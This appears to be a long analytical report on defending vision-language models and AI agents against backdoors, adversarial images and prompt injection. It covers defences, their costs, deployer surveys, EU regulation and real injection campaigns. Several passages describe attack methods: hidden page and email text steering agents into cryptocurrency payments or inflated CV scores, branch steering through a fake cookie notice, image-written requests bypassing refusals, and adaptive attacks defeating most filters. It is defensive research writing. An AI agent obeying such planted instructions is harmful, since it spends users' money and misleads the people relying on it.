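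These results rule out a test that catches every possible backdoor, but ordinary backdoors aren't necessarily hard to find. Most of the attacks described here use no cryptography, and many leave visible traces.

### What can customers of closed models check?

A company that uses a model through a provider's service never receives the files, so it can't check hashes, scan code or read weights. It can still test the model's behaviour and filter the answers with a tool such as ONION-R, which needs only their text. However, an inspector who can only send queries can't detect the signature-based backdoor. Customers therefore depend on the provider to keep its staff and suppliers from tampering with the model.

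Hardware can give customers some evidence about which model they are using. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that outside software, including the machine operator's, can't read or change. The processor signs a record of what was loaded into the environment, and the customer can verify the signature. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, point out that this record describes only the starting state. Someone who exploits a flaw in the software could later replace the weights, or the system could send a request to a smaller model, and the record would stay the same.

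Their system, EVOLVE, also monitors the program while it runs, checking each attempt to write to memory outside the program's temporary working area. It then issues a signed statement linking the customer's input, the chosen model and the answer. On average, this made requests take 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The researchers didn't test anything close to the size of a VLM, so the slowdown for one is unknown.

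Such a statement would show that a particular model produced an answer, but a backdoored model can produce a valid one. The customer can learn anything about tampering only if someone with access to the weights, such as an outside assessor, has also inspected that exact model and published its hash.

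## Which protections for the image channel work, and what do they cost?

A deployer who has inspected the model still has to deal with hostile images. Protections can act at the source of an image, on the image itself, inside the model, or after the model produces its output. Some blur details that users ask about, while others stop an assistant from doing some tasks.

### At the source

A camera can sign each frame with a secret key that it stores. The robot's software discards any frame without a valid signature, so an intruder on the connection can't insert false pictures without the key. Signing doesn't change the pixels, so the model performs as well as before on ordinary images. But the signature only shows which camera took the picture, so if an attacker puts a misleading sign in front of the lens, the software still accepts the frame.

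Uploaded pictures are harder to authenticate because the uploader often got them from someone else. Software can still attach a provenance label, which records where each piece of content came from. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends these labels. It also advises developers to treat text extracted from images as untrusted and to recheck a model's plan before carrying it out. The paper's experiments used only text, and its proposed defence is still untested.

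Labeling the source of content within the model's input gives only weak protection, because models don't reliably follow role markers. The protection is stronger when ordinary software enforces the label, for example by refusing any payment whose account number came from a stranger's image.

### On the image

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off their finest detail, where much of a faint perturbation lies. Ran and Zhao (2026) tested it in *MissClick* on a model that outputs the screen coordinates of a click. Using the model's weights, they computed pixel changes that made the model miss the right button or field 75% of the time. Compression cut this to below 21% but also lowered accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%. If errors are independent, that loss reduces the chance of completing a task that needs five correct clicks in a row from 42% to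 31%.

Even without an attack, the model misses 20.75% of its targets on compressed screenshots. If Ran and Zhao counted every miss as a successful attack, compression removed nearly all of the attack's effect. They caution that the result doesn't show how well compression would work against an adaptive attacker, who could include the compression step in the search for an attack.

The benefit of compression also varies by model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that an attack built on other models still succeeded 29% of the time on average after compression, with rates from 8.4% on GPT-4o to 74.4% on OpenFlamingo, an older open model. Yang and colleagues tested five defences against their CrossMPI attack, including random resizing and small rotations. JPEG compression consistently weakened the attack, but the team still calls for stronger defences.

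Purification is a more thorough treatment. It adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to restore the picture. The noisy picture is

*x*(*t*) = √α(*t*) *x* + √(1 − α(*t*)) *n*,

where *x* is the attacked image, *n* is random noise, and α(*t*) falls from 1 towards 0 as the process continues. If it stops too early, the attack survives. If it stops too late, the diffusion model has to guess at details such as the letters on a shop sign.

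*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes DiffCAP, which adds noise to an image in small steps and runs each version through a vision encoder. It stops adding noise when two successive versions produce nearly the same vector, whereas an earlier method, DiffPure, adds the same amount of noise to every image. The table shows the percentage of questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly on clean images and on images with changes of up to 4/255. The attacker knew the model but not the purification step.

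| Defence | Questions about text, clean / attacked | General questions, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL, a trainable form of JPEG | 34.6 / 21.1 | 68.8 / 45.8 |
| DiffPure | 20.9 / 22.2 | 67.3 / 66.0 |
| DiffCAP | 28.3 / 28.9 | 70.3 / 68.5 |
| FARE, a robust vision encoder | 27.6 / 10.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 |

Purification removes almost all of the attack's effect, but it makes the model much worse at reading text, on receipts or screens for example. On clean images, the model loses nearly a quarter of its correct answers about text with DiffCAP and 44% with DiffPure. FARE was probably tested under harder conditions than the purifiers, because the attacker could compute gradients through the encoder itself.

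Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against attackers who knew about it. With changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell only from 69.9% to 66.9% on general questions and from 25.1% to 21.7% on questions about text. But these attacks may have been too weak. In the same tests, the ordinary attack left the undefended model with 23.4% of general questions correct, while the attack in the table had reduced that to zero with changes half as large.

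Tests on image classifiers provide stronger evidence against purification. *TARO* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called DiffBreak reduced accuracy to 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers, including a version of DiffPure. A newer purifier resisted the attack better. The test used a few dozen tiny photographs and no VLM, so it doesn't give a failure rate for DiffCAP. It does show that random noise alone doesn't stop a determined attacker.

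Image filters also do little against a backdoor with a visible trigger. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), the trigger was an object in view of a robot's camera, and the backdoor still worked at least 87% of the time after heavy compression or added noise. A filter that hid the object would also hide the things the robot has to pick up.

Image filters don't stop written instructions, because a good filter keeps words legible. To catch these instructions, a deployer can extract the text and run it through a classifier that detects commands. This has little downside for pictures without text, but the extraction program may miss words that the VLM can read, and attackers can rephrase a command until the classifier no longer flags it.

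### When the attacker knows the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

In the automated attacks, a program writes a text, scores the result and uses the best attempts to produce the next ones. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the results for five defences against prompt injection.

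| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens the input with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

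A fixed set of attacks had succeeded only about 1% of the time against the first two and 2% against MetaSecAlign. One text got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help here because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request. The system-prompt warning that had no significant overall effect in VPI-Bench is the same kind of defence.

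On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either, but Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

All of these tests used text. Images probably give an attacker an advantage because, as the researchers note, gradient methods that need little computation have reliably broken defences against altered images for years. But the tests gave attackers large computing budgets and, for the classifiers, a confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails someone a picture has neither, so 90% is too high an estimate for that case.

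Training a model to treat text in images as untrusted is a version of the approach behind MetaSecAlign. It can help, and developers' newer models do resist far more injections than older ones. But a model that treats all text in a scene as untrusted will also ignore helpful text, as GPT-5 usually did in the tests by Chang, Xue and colleagues. Tests on clean images without text won't reveal this drawback.

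### Robust vision encoders

One kind of training has held up better against informed attackers. Adversarial training solves

minimise the average over (*x*, *q*, *y*) of max *L*(θ; *x* + δ, *q*, *y*), with |δ*ᵢ*| ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the model's weights, *L* is its error on the correct answer *y*, and the maximum is over the perturbation δ. For each training picture, the inner step searches for the small change that does the most damage. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly anyway. The attacks improve along with the model, whereas MetaSecAlign learned from attacks prepared in advance.

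In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA around several encoders trained this way. They attacked each version with full access to its weights, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Model | Caption score, clean / attacked | Correct answers (%), clean / attacked |
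|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5 / 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of the rest of the model | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2 |

The best encoders lower accuracy on clean images by only a few points, but the attack still halves the number of correct answers. They are better at preventing an attacker from forcing a particular output. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that attackers could always make a model with a standard encoder produce a chosen caption, while large robust encoders resisted much better. For an assistant with access to tools, this resistance matters more than the lost accuracy.

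To get this protection, Malik and colleagues had to start with a robust encoder and rebuild the VLM around it. Adding adversarial training to an ordinary model doesn't provide it. When they trained LLaVA on attacked images but kept its standard encoder, its caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still scored zero under attack. Adversarial training also covers only small pixel changes, so a model with a robust encoder can still follow instructions printed on a poster.

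### How AVERT works

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, describe a November 2026 defence that tries to avoid these losses by changing only suspicious answers. It works inside the language model, where components called attention heads pass information between tokens. At position *i*, a head outputs

*zᵢ* = Σ*ₘ* *aᵢₘvₘ*,

where *vₘ* is a vector, called a value, that represents token *m*, and *aᵢₘ* is the weight the head gives it. All information about the picture reaches the text through the values of the visual tokens. The researchers found that attacks which force a fixed output tend to shift these values in a shared direction.

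The defence has four steps.

1. The model answers the user's question as usual, and software records the outputs of every attention head.
2. For each head, the software compares these outputs with averages from 273 clean images. It looks for directions *u* in which the ratio λ(*u*) = *u*ᵀ*Cu* / *u*ᵀ*Bu* is unusually high, where *C* describes the current input and *B* the clean images. These directions, together with the overall shift from the clean average, form the "anomalous value subspace".
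3. The software tests whether the answer depends on that subspace. It removes the directions and measures how much less likely the answer becomes, using the three tokens that lose the most. It also replaces the user's question with unrelated ones, such as a sum, and measures whether the same answer remains likely.
4. If either test gives a suspicious result, the model answers again with the directions removed. Otherwise the user receives the original answer.

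The tests are necessary because the directions also carry useful information, such as the shapes of letters. For Qwen2-VL, the first test flags an answer if the probability of those three tokens falls by a factor of about 36 on average. The probability usually falls much less when an attacker hasn't forced the answer, because the answer then depends on many features of the picture. The second test catches an answer like "visit this website" that an attacker makes the model give whatever the user asks.

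Nguyen and colleagues report that AVERT reduced average attack success on four open VLMs from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, while keeping 96–98.5% of the models' performance on 13 ordinary benchmarks. DiffPure stopped every attack in the same tests but kept only 67.5–89.3% of the performance, with the largest losses on documents, charts and web pages. On Qwen2-VL, a request took 2.13 times as long with AVERT and 6.84 times as long with DiffPure.

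Removing the attacker's text doesn't always give the user a good answer. On two of the four types of attack, the repaired model answered the user's question correctly 64% of the time on average, compared with 76% for DiffPure. For instance, the repaired model sometimes described a dog when asked about one that wasn't in the picture.

In these tests the attacker knew the model but not the defence. The researchers then used Qwen2-VL to build images against AVERT itself. When they searched for images whose effect would survive the removal step, those meant to work for any question succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% without AVERT. Those made for one known question succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% without AVERT.

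A second attack also tried to keep the answer below both alarm thresholds. It never succeeded with images designed to work with any question, but succeeded 14.6% of the time with images made for a single question. The researchers argue that an attacker has to weaken the injection to hide it, since few of these images worked even on the undefended model. But the percentages imply that, of 48 images made for a single question, eight worked without AVERT and seven worked against it. AVERT made such images hard to find but did little to stop them once found, so a better search could raise the success rate considerably.

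AVERT also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that uses GPT-6.2 or Claude through a provider's service can't install it, although the provider could. Each model needs its own clean reference images and thresholds. The researchers tested only computed pixel changes, so the results don't cover readable instructions or jailbreaks. They set the thresholds to flag up to 5% of clean answers, and long answers trigger the alarm more often than short ones.

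### How many alarms would be real?

As with inspecting models, false alarms can far outnumber real ones, because most services receive far more ordinary pictures than attacks. Suppose people upload a million images, ten of which are attacks. AVERT would flag about 50,000 of the clean ones. Even if it also caught all ten attacks, only

10 / 50,010 ≈ 0.02%

of the alarms would be real, or about one in 5,000.

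This does limited harm when the software just answers again, because the user may get a slightly worse answer but is not refused. It would be a serious problem if each alarm blocked an upload or needed a staff member to check it. At one minute per image, checking 50,000 alarms would take 833 hours.

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. In one test on Qwen2-VL, AVERT stopped 78.6% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. At that rate, it would flag 2,500 clean images in the example above and catch about eight attacks, so about one alarm in 300 would be real. The proportion also depends on how common attacks are among the uploads. If one image in 100 were an attack, about one alarm in six would be real even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

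### Limits on what the model can do

Many security researchers conclude that deployers should stop relying on filters and design systems that stay safe when an injection succeeds, by letting it achieve as little as possible. They reason that a language model has no dependable boundary between data and instructions, so a filter has to recognise hostile content by its appearance. An attacker can keep changing that appearance until something works, and one success may be enough.

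The simplest way to do this is least privilege, which means giving an assistant only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises documents doesn't need to send email. A general computer-use agent is harder to restrict because its basic action is clicking a point on the screen. The same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is there.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit an agent's actions based on the user's intention and the current situation. Developers write rules in advance with the help of automated tools, and a service in the operating system blocks any action the rules don't allow. Text on a web page can't rewrite the rules, but an attacker can still misuse an action the rules permit.

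Asking the user to confirm actions is another common limit. Gong and colleagues consider it inadequate alone, partly because it makes the assistant less convenient. A user who has to approve every click may save little effort, and one who gets dozens of requests a day will probably stop reading them. Confirmation works better for a few serious actions, if the request states the consequence, such as the amount and recipient of a payment.

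A stronger design separates reading from planning. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues built such a system for computer-use agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Suppose a user wants the price of a flight copied into a spreadsheet. One model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a complete program before the system takes any screenshots. The program includes branches for what might appear on screen, such as a cookie notice that the agent has to close.

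The program uses a second model to answer narrow questions about the screen, such as where the search box is or whether a notice is visible. Ordinary software uses the answers to choose among the program's branches. If the page contains an instruction to email the user's passwords, no email is sent, because the program has no step that sends one and the planner never receives the page. This guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so an adaptive attacker can't bypass it by rewording the instruction.

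### How much usefulness is lost?

The usual objection is that an assistant restricted in this way can't do much of what people want. If a user says "do what this email asks", the necessary steps are in the untrusted email, and a planner that has no access to it can't specify them. Foerster and colleagues accept that such tasks are a basic limitation.

The researchers measured the loss on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the separation. With the separation, the agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The researchers had also limited the original agent to 15 steps per task. They attribute its 37.7%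 success rate, well below the 58.1% published for 50 steps, to that limit. The loss is probably larger when compared with an agent without that limit.

Counting only previously solved tasks leaves out any new ones that the separated system can do. For UI-TARS, a weaker agent, these new tasks offset most of the loss. It solved 24.4% of all tasks without the separation, and the reported counts imply about 22% with it on a single attempt. The planner affects performance more than the model that reads the screen does, and the planners in these tests date from 2025, so newer models may lose less.

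The extra computation is modest. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant that returned to the planner at every step, without showing it the screen's content, used 29.6 times as many.

The separation also leaves the agent open to an attack that the researchers call branch steering. An attacker can deceive the model that reads the screen, so that the software takes a harmful branch or clicks in the wrong place, but can't add a step to the plan. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program had a legitimate step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. In another, computed pixel changes in a banner caused a similar wrong click.

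Checking the screen reader's answers against the page's code and against other models did not rule out either attack. Adding the check by other models raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent. Branch steering gives an attacker much less freedom than ordinary injection, since the attacker could cause a fraudulent transfer only if the plan already included a transfer. The risk is therefore greatest for tasks that involve payments or private data from the start.

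Containment has almost no downside for many services that accept uploaded pictures, because the model needs no tools to produce a label or a description. But containment can't stop an attack from making the description itself wrong, which is how the attacks on medical scans did harm.

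## Do deployers skip the review, and have attackers taken advantage?

The critics' fourth premise is that deployers seldom inspect their models or protect the channel that images arrive through. The evidence is mostly counts of what companies publish and surveys of what they say they do. Nearly all of it concerns AI products in general, so it is only indirect evidence about systems that take images.

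### What would a rigorous review contain?

At the photo-sharing site that downloads a model to screen uploads, reviewers would first inspect the model's file hashes, code and weights. They would then attack the finished service with hostile pictures, including some that look different once the software shrinks them, and revise each attack that failed. They would repeat the tests whenever the model or the software around it changed.

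Reviewers can't test every picture, so they have to choose what to test. Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on that work and recommends starting from the harm a product could do and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. On the photo site, the worst outcome may be a dangerous picture that goes online labelled "Safe". The reviewers would look for any route to that label, whether through altered weights, the resizing step or words in the picture.

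A company that rents a closed model has to leave the inspection of the weights to its provider.

### What companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five operated a browser or computer, and thirteen automated work inside companies. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and built-in restrictions. That made 240 entries, and for 135 of them they found nothing public.

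Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own safety reports. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on it. This matters because the same model can behave differently in different tools, as in the Ghostcommit tests, where the same Claude model leaked secrets in two coding tools and refused in a third.

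Input protection was also poorly documented. The researchers found defences against prompt injection for seven agents, and found that developers isolate nine agents from the rest of the computer. They found no safeguards of any kind for another nine.

These figures cover only what companies published, and a company may test a product without telling anyone. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they saw no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. HubSpot, which sells agents for business tasks, had commissioned a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a system, but had published neither the method nor the results. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Developers may therefore have privately tested many of the 25 agents without published results,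 or very few.

But customers gain little from a test whose results are private, because they can't tell whether the testers tried hostile images or only typed text.

The Index also leaves out two groups that matter to the critics' argument. It selects products that are popular or come from large developers, so it provides little evidence about small firms that build on open models. It doesn't cover robots either. Staufer and colleagues know of no comparable framework for documenting agentic systems, and there is no similar count of missing disclosures for robot makers.

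### What companies say they do

Surveys can reveal unpublished reviews, but their results differ widely. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed the tools periodically, 24% reviewed them once, and about a third had no process.

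The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks.

The two surveys asked different questions of different companies. The World Economic Forum's respondents include employers with more than 100,000 staff, while the UK survey represents all businesses, most of which are very small. The UK figure is too low as an estimate for firms already using AI, because it also counts firms that were only considering it and had nothing to protect yet. In both surveys, at least a substantial minority of organisations had no process.

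Having a process also doesn't mean the review is thorough. A company that sends its supplier a short questionnaire might answer yes without ever having tested the product with an adversarial image.

Neither figure measures whether companies check where a model came from. The closest measure in the UK government survey is the share of businesses that review cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers, which was 15% overall, 48% among large businesses and 12% among the smallest. A stranger who uploads a model to a public hub isn't a supplier in the usual sense, so fewer firms may check that source.

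*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a third survey, in which more than 300 security professionals reported what their organisations protect. The organisations most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and least often with products made for AI security. The assets least likely to have dedicated controls included the prompts, retrieved content and memory that an agent works from. A picture on a web page would belong to that group once an agent had loaded it.

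Respondents knew about this gap, because the same material was one of the two things they most often named as their greatest worry. An existing tool may cover part of the problem even without a dedicated control, but text filters miss instructions inside a photograph.

One reason may be that nobody is responsible for AI security. Zeltser reports that one in eight respondents said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable for it. Respondents in this small group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose chief security officer was accountable.

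*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. Letting an agent act alone may be reasonable when it can only sort files, but it is harder to defend if the company can't find out afterwards what the agent did.

### Reviews that do take place

Some deployers do review vision-language models. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 AI products, and some of that work dealt with images.

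In one operation, the team tested whether a VLM would help with illegal activities. The model usually refused typed requests but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions over an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the image input was much more vulnerable than the text input. They give no success rates and don't name the model.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found no such advantage for images in the four models they tested. The two results are compatible because how well a model refuses requests written in images depends on its training. A deployer can't assume that either input is safer and needs to test both. In Microsoft's test the attacker was also the user, so it didn't measure how often a stranger's image could override a user's request.

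Another operation found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to reach systems inside the company's network. No test of the model would have revealed this weakness, because the attack did not depend on what the model would have seen in the video. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

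The leading laboratories also test their models against injections, as the results from OpenAI and Anthropic showed, and both companies have recently given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

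These arrangements partly address an earlier finding in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. But giving outsiders access to a laboratory doesn't guarantee that they will test the image channel. METR's October review of Anthropic, for example, dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. That is different from the risk that an outsider uses an image to take control of the model.

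### Do these reviews reach ordinary deployers?

A laboratory's tests help the many companies that build on its models. Almost all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If Anthropic makes Claude better at resisting injections, every product that uses the new version may benefit.

However, the laboratory can't test each customer's product. It doesn't know which tools a customer will connect, how the customer's software resizes pictures, or whether the product asks for approval before a payment. Staufer and colleagues describe this split in HubSpot's agents, where the platform can't foresee every use and the business using it can't inspect the model.

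A small firm that downloads an altered copy of an open model gets less protection from the original developer's testing. Even if the developer tested the official release thoroughly, those tests don't cover changes that someone else made later. The firm would have to inspect the copy itself, and judging by the UK figures, the smallest businesses are the least likely to check their suppliers. No survey here measures how many small firms use altered copies, or how many compare the files with the originals.

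Large developers do review their models, sometimes with images, but many deployers have no process for reviewing AI tools or haven't shown that their process covers images. The surveys don't support critics' claim that most deployers carry out no review.

### What do the rules require?

The EU's AI Act addresses both kinds of attack, but the relevant duties don't apply yet. *Article 15*, published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against tampering with training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning), and against inputs designed to cause mistakes (adversarial examples).

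A compromised vision encoder would count as model poisoning, and a picture with computed pixel changes would count as an adversarial example. The article doesn't mention images or prompt injection. Its general duty to resist outsiders seems broad enough to cover attacks that use words in a picture, but the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to argue about how much protection a given product needs.

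The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The table gives the current dates for the rules most relevant to VLMs.

| Rule | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, stand-alone systems | Hiring, education, credit and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
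| AI Act, Article 15, systems in regulated products | Safety components of products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, AI requirements | Robots and other machines | To apply by 2 August 2028; not yet written |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, full product rules | Security of hardware and software products | December 2027 |
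| US accord (voluntary) | Outside auditors for six companies | 31 December 2026 |

A recruiter's assistant that ranks candidates would fall in the first row, because employment decisions count as high-risk. A browser assistant that buys glasses probably falls outside Article 15. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

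The Omnibus removed machinery, including robots, from most of the AI Act's direct requirements so that manufacturers wouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including those on cybersecurity. Until it does, robot makers can't know exactly what protections the law will require against misleading signs or tampered models.

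The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products more widely. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. This duty began more than a year before the full product rules, according to the NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page. It applies to vulnerabilities in general, and it is unclear whether a manufacturer would decide that a model has a vulnerability if it followed instructions in an image.

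Other documents offer companies guidance but are not binding. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks covers both tampered models and hostile inputs and supplies a shared vocabulary for them. In 2025, the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems, which list data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks. Companies can choose to follow these requirements, or customers can write them into contracts.

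The US accord is also voluntary, and it doesn't cover small firms that use downloaded models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

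### Injections outside the laboratory

Criminals have started to use prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to visit them.

One page imitated a software library's documentation. Its hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

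Zscaler then tested its own agent on the pages, using 26 different models. Four of the 26 (15%) made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but no model did so when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. Zscaler ran these tests in a controlled environment, so they don't show that the attackers collected money from any agent.

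Email attackers use similar methods. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message analysed by the security company Barracuda. It contained a password-protected attachment meant to trick the human reader, and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox. If the reader overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

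Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. A CV contained hidden text instructing a screening tool to score the candidate 10 out of 10. The CV attack closely resembles the job candidate's attack on a recruiter's assistant, except that the instruction was in the document's text rather than in a scanned picture.

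None of the techniques in the two reports involves images. The attackers moved text off the visible page, made it invisible, or put it in comments, encoded data and other parts of the file that people don't see. Most of this text never appears on the screen, so an assistant that worked only from screenshots would not receive it. These campaigns confirm that attackers target AI assistants, but they are weak evidence of how often attackers use images.

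Attackers have altered images to fool older kinds of machine learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector. The pages' creators used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos, which don't require computing changes from the detector's internals. This fits Microsoft's experience that basic methods often work as well as gradient-based ones.

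For backdoored VLMs and attacked robots, there appears to be no confirmed case outside research. The LiteLLM compromise affected ordinary software, not a model.

### Is the risk low, or is detection poor?

The small number of recorded attacks could mean that few happen. Criminals have easier methods, such as phishing, which 38% of businesses in the UK government survey identified in the previous 12 months. An attacker who can fool an employee with an email, or an assistant with hidden text, has little reason to craft a malicious image. Backdoors are even less attractive, since the attacker has to persuade someone to install the altered model and then wait.

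Attackers have also had few targets until recently. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 24 appeared or received major new abilities in 2024 or 2025. In the late-2025 survey, only 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. The absence of attacks on a product when hardly anyone used it is weak evidence about what will happen when many people do.

The other possibility is that attacks happen and nobody recognises them. An attack enters the public record only if the victim notices that something went wrong, traces it to an image, and tells someone. Each step is difficult. A company that can't audit its agents' actions may never connect a leaked file to a picture, and a text-only log may not keep the picture.

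Victims also often don't report the attacks they know about. In the UK survey, only 40% of businesses that identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one outside the organisation. According to the survey, its results also miss attacks that organisations failed to identify.

Some invented numbers show how much this could hide. Suppose victims notice one image attack in ten, trace half of those to the image, and make 40% of the traced cases public. Then 2% of attacks become public, and the chance that *n* attacks leave no public case is

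0.98ⁿ,

if each becomes public independently of the others. After 148 attacks, that chance is still about 5%. After 1,000 it is practically zero. With these rates, an empty record would fit dozens of attacks but not thousands.

Victims probably notice some types of harm much more often than others. A user whose assistant sends money to a stranger is likely to notice, so the thin record of incidents is reasonable evidence that image attacks haven't yet caused many large thefts. An employer whose screening tool scores one candidate too high, or a shopper who receives a biased recommendation, may never find out, so the record is very weak evidence that those harms are rare.

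People notice when an attack makes a robot hit something, but investigators may blame a software fault. If the attacker used a misleading sign and has since removed it, the only evidence may be the camera's recording, if the operator kept it.

Better reporting could help distinguish between the two explanations. ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, has run a platform for reports under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The platform will help with image attacks only if manufacturers keep the images their products received and recognise that they must report a successful injection.
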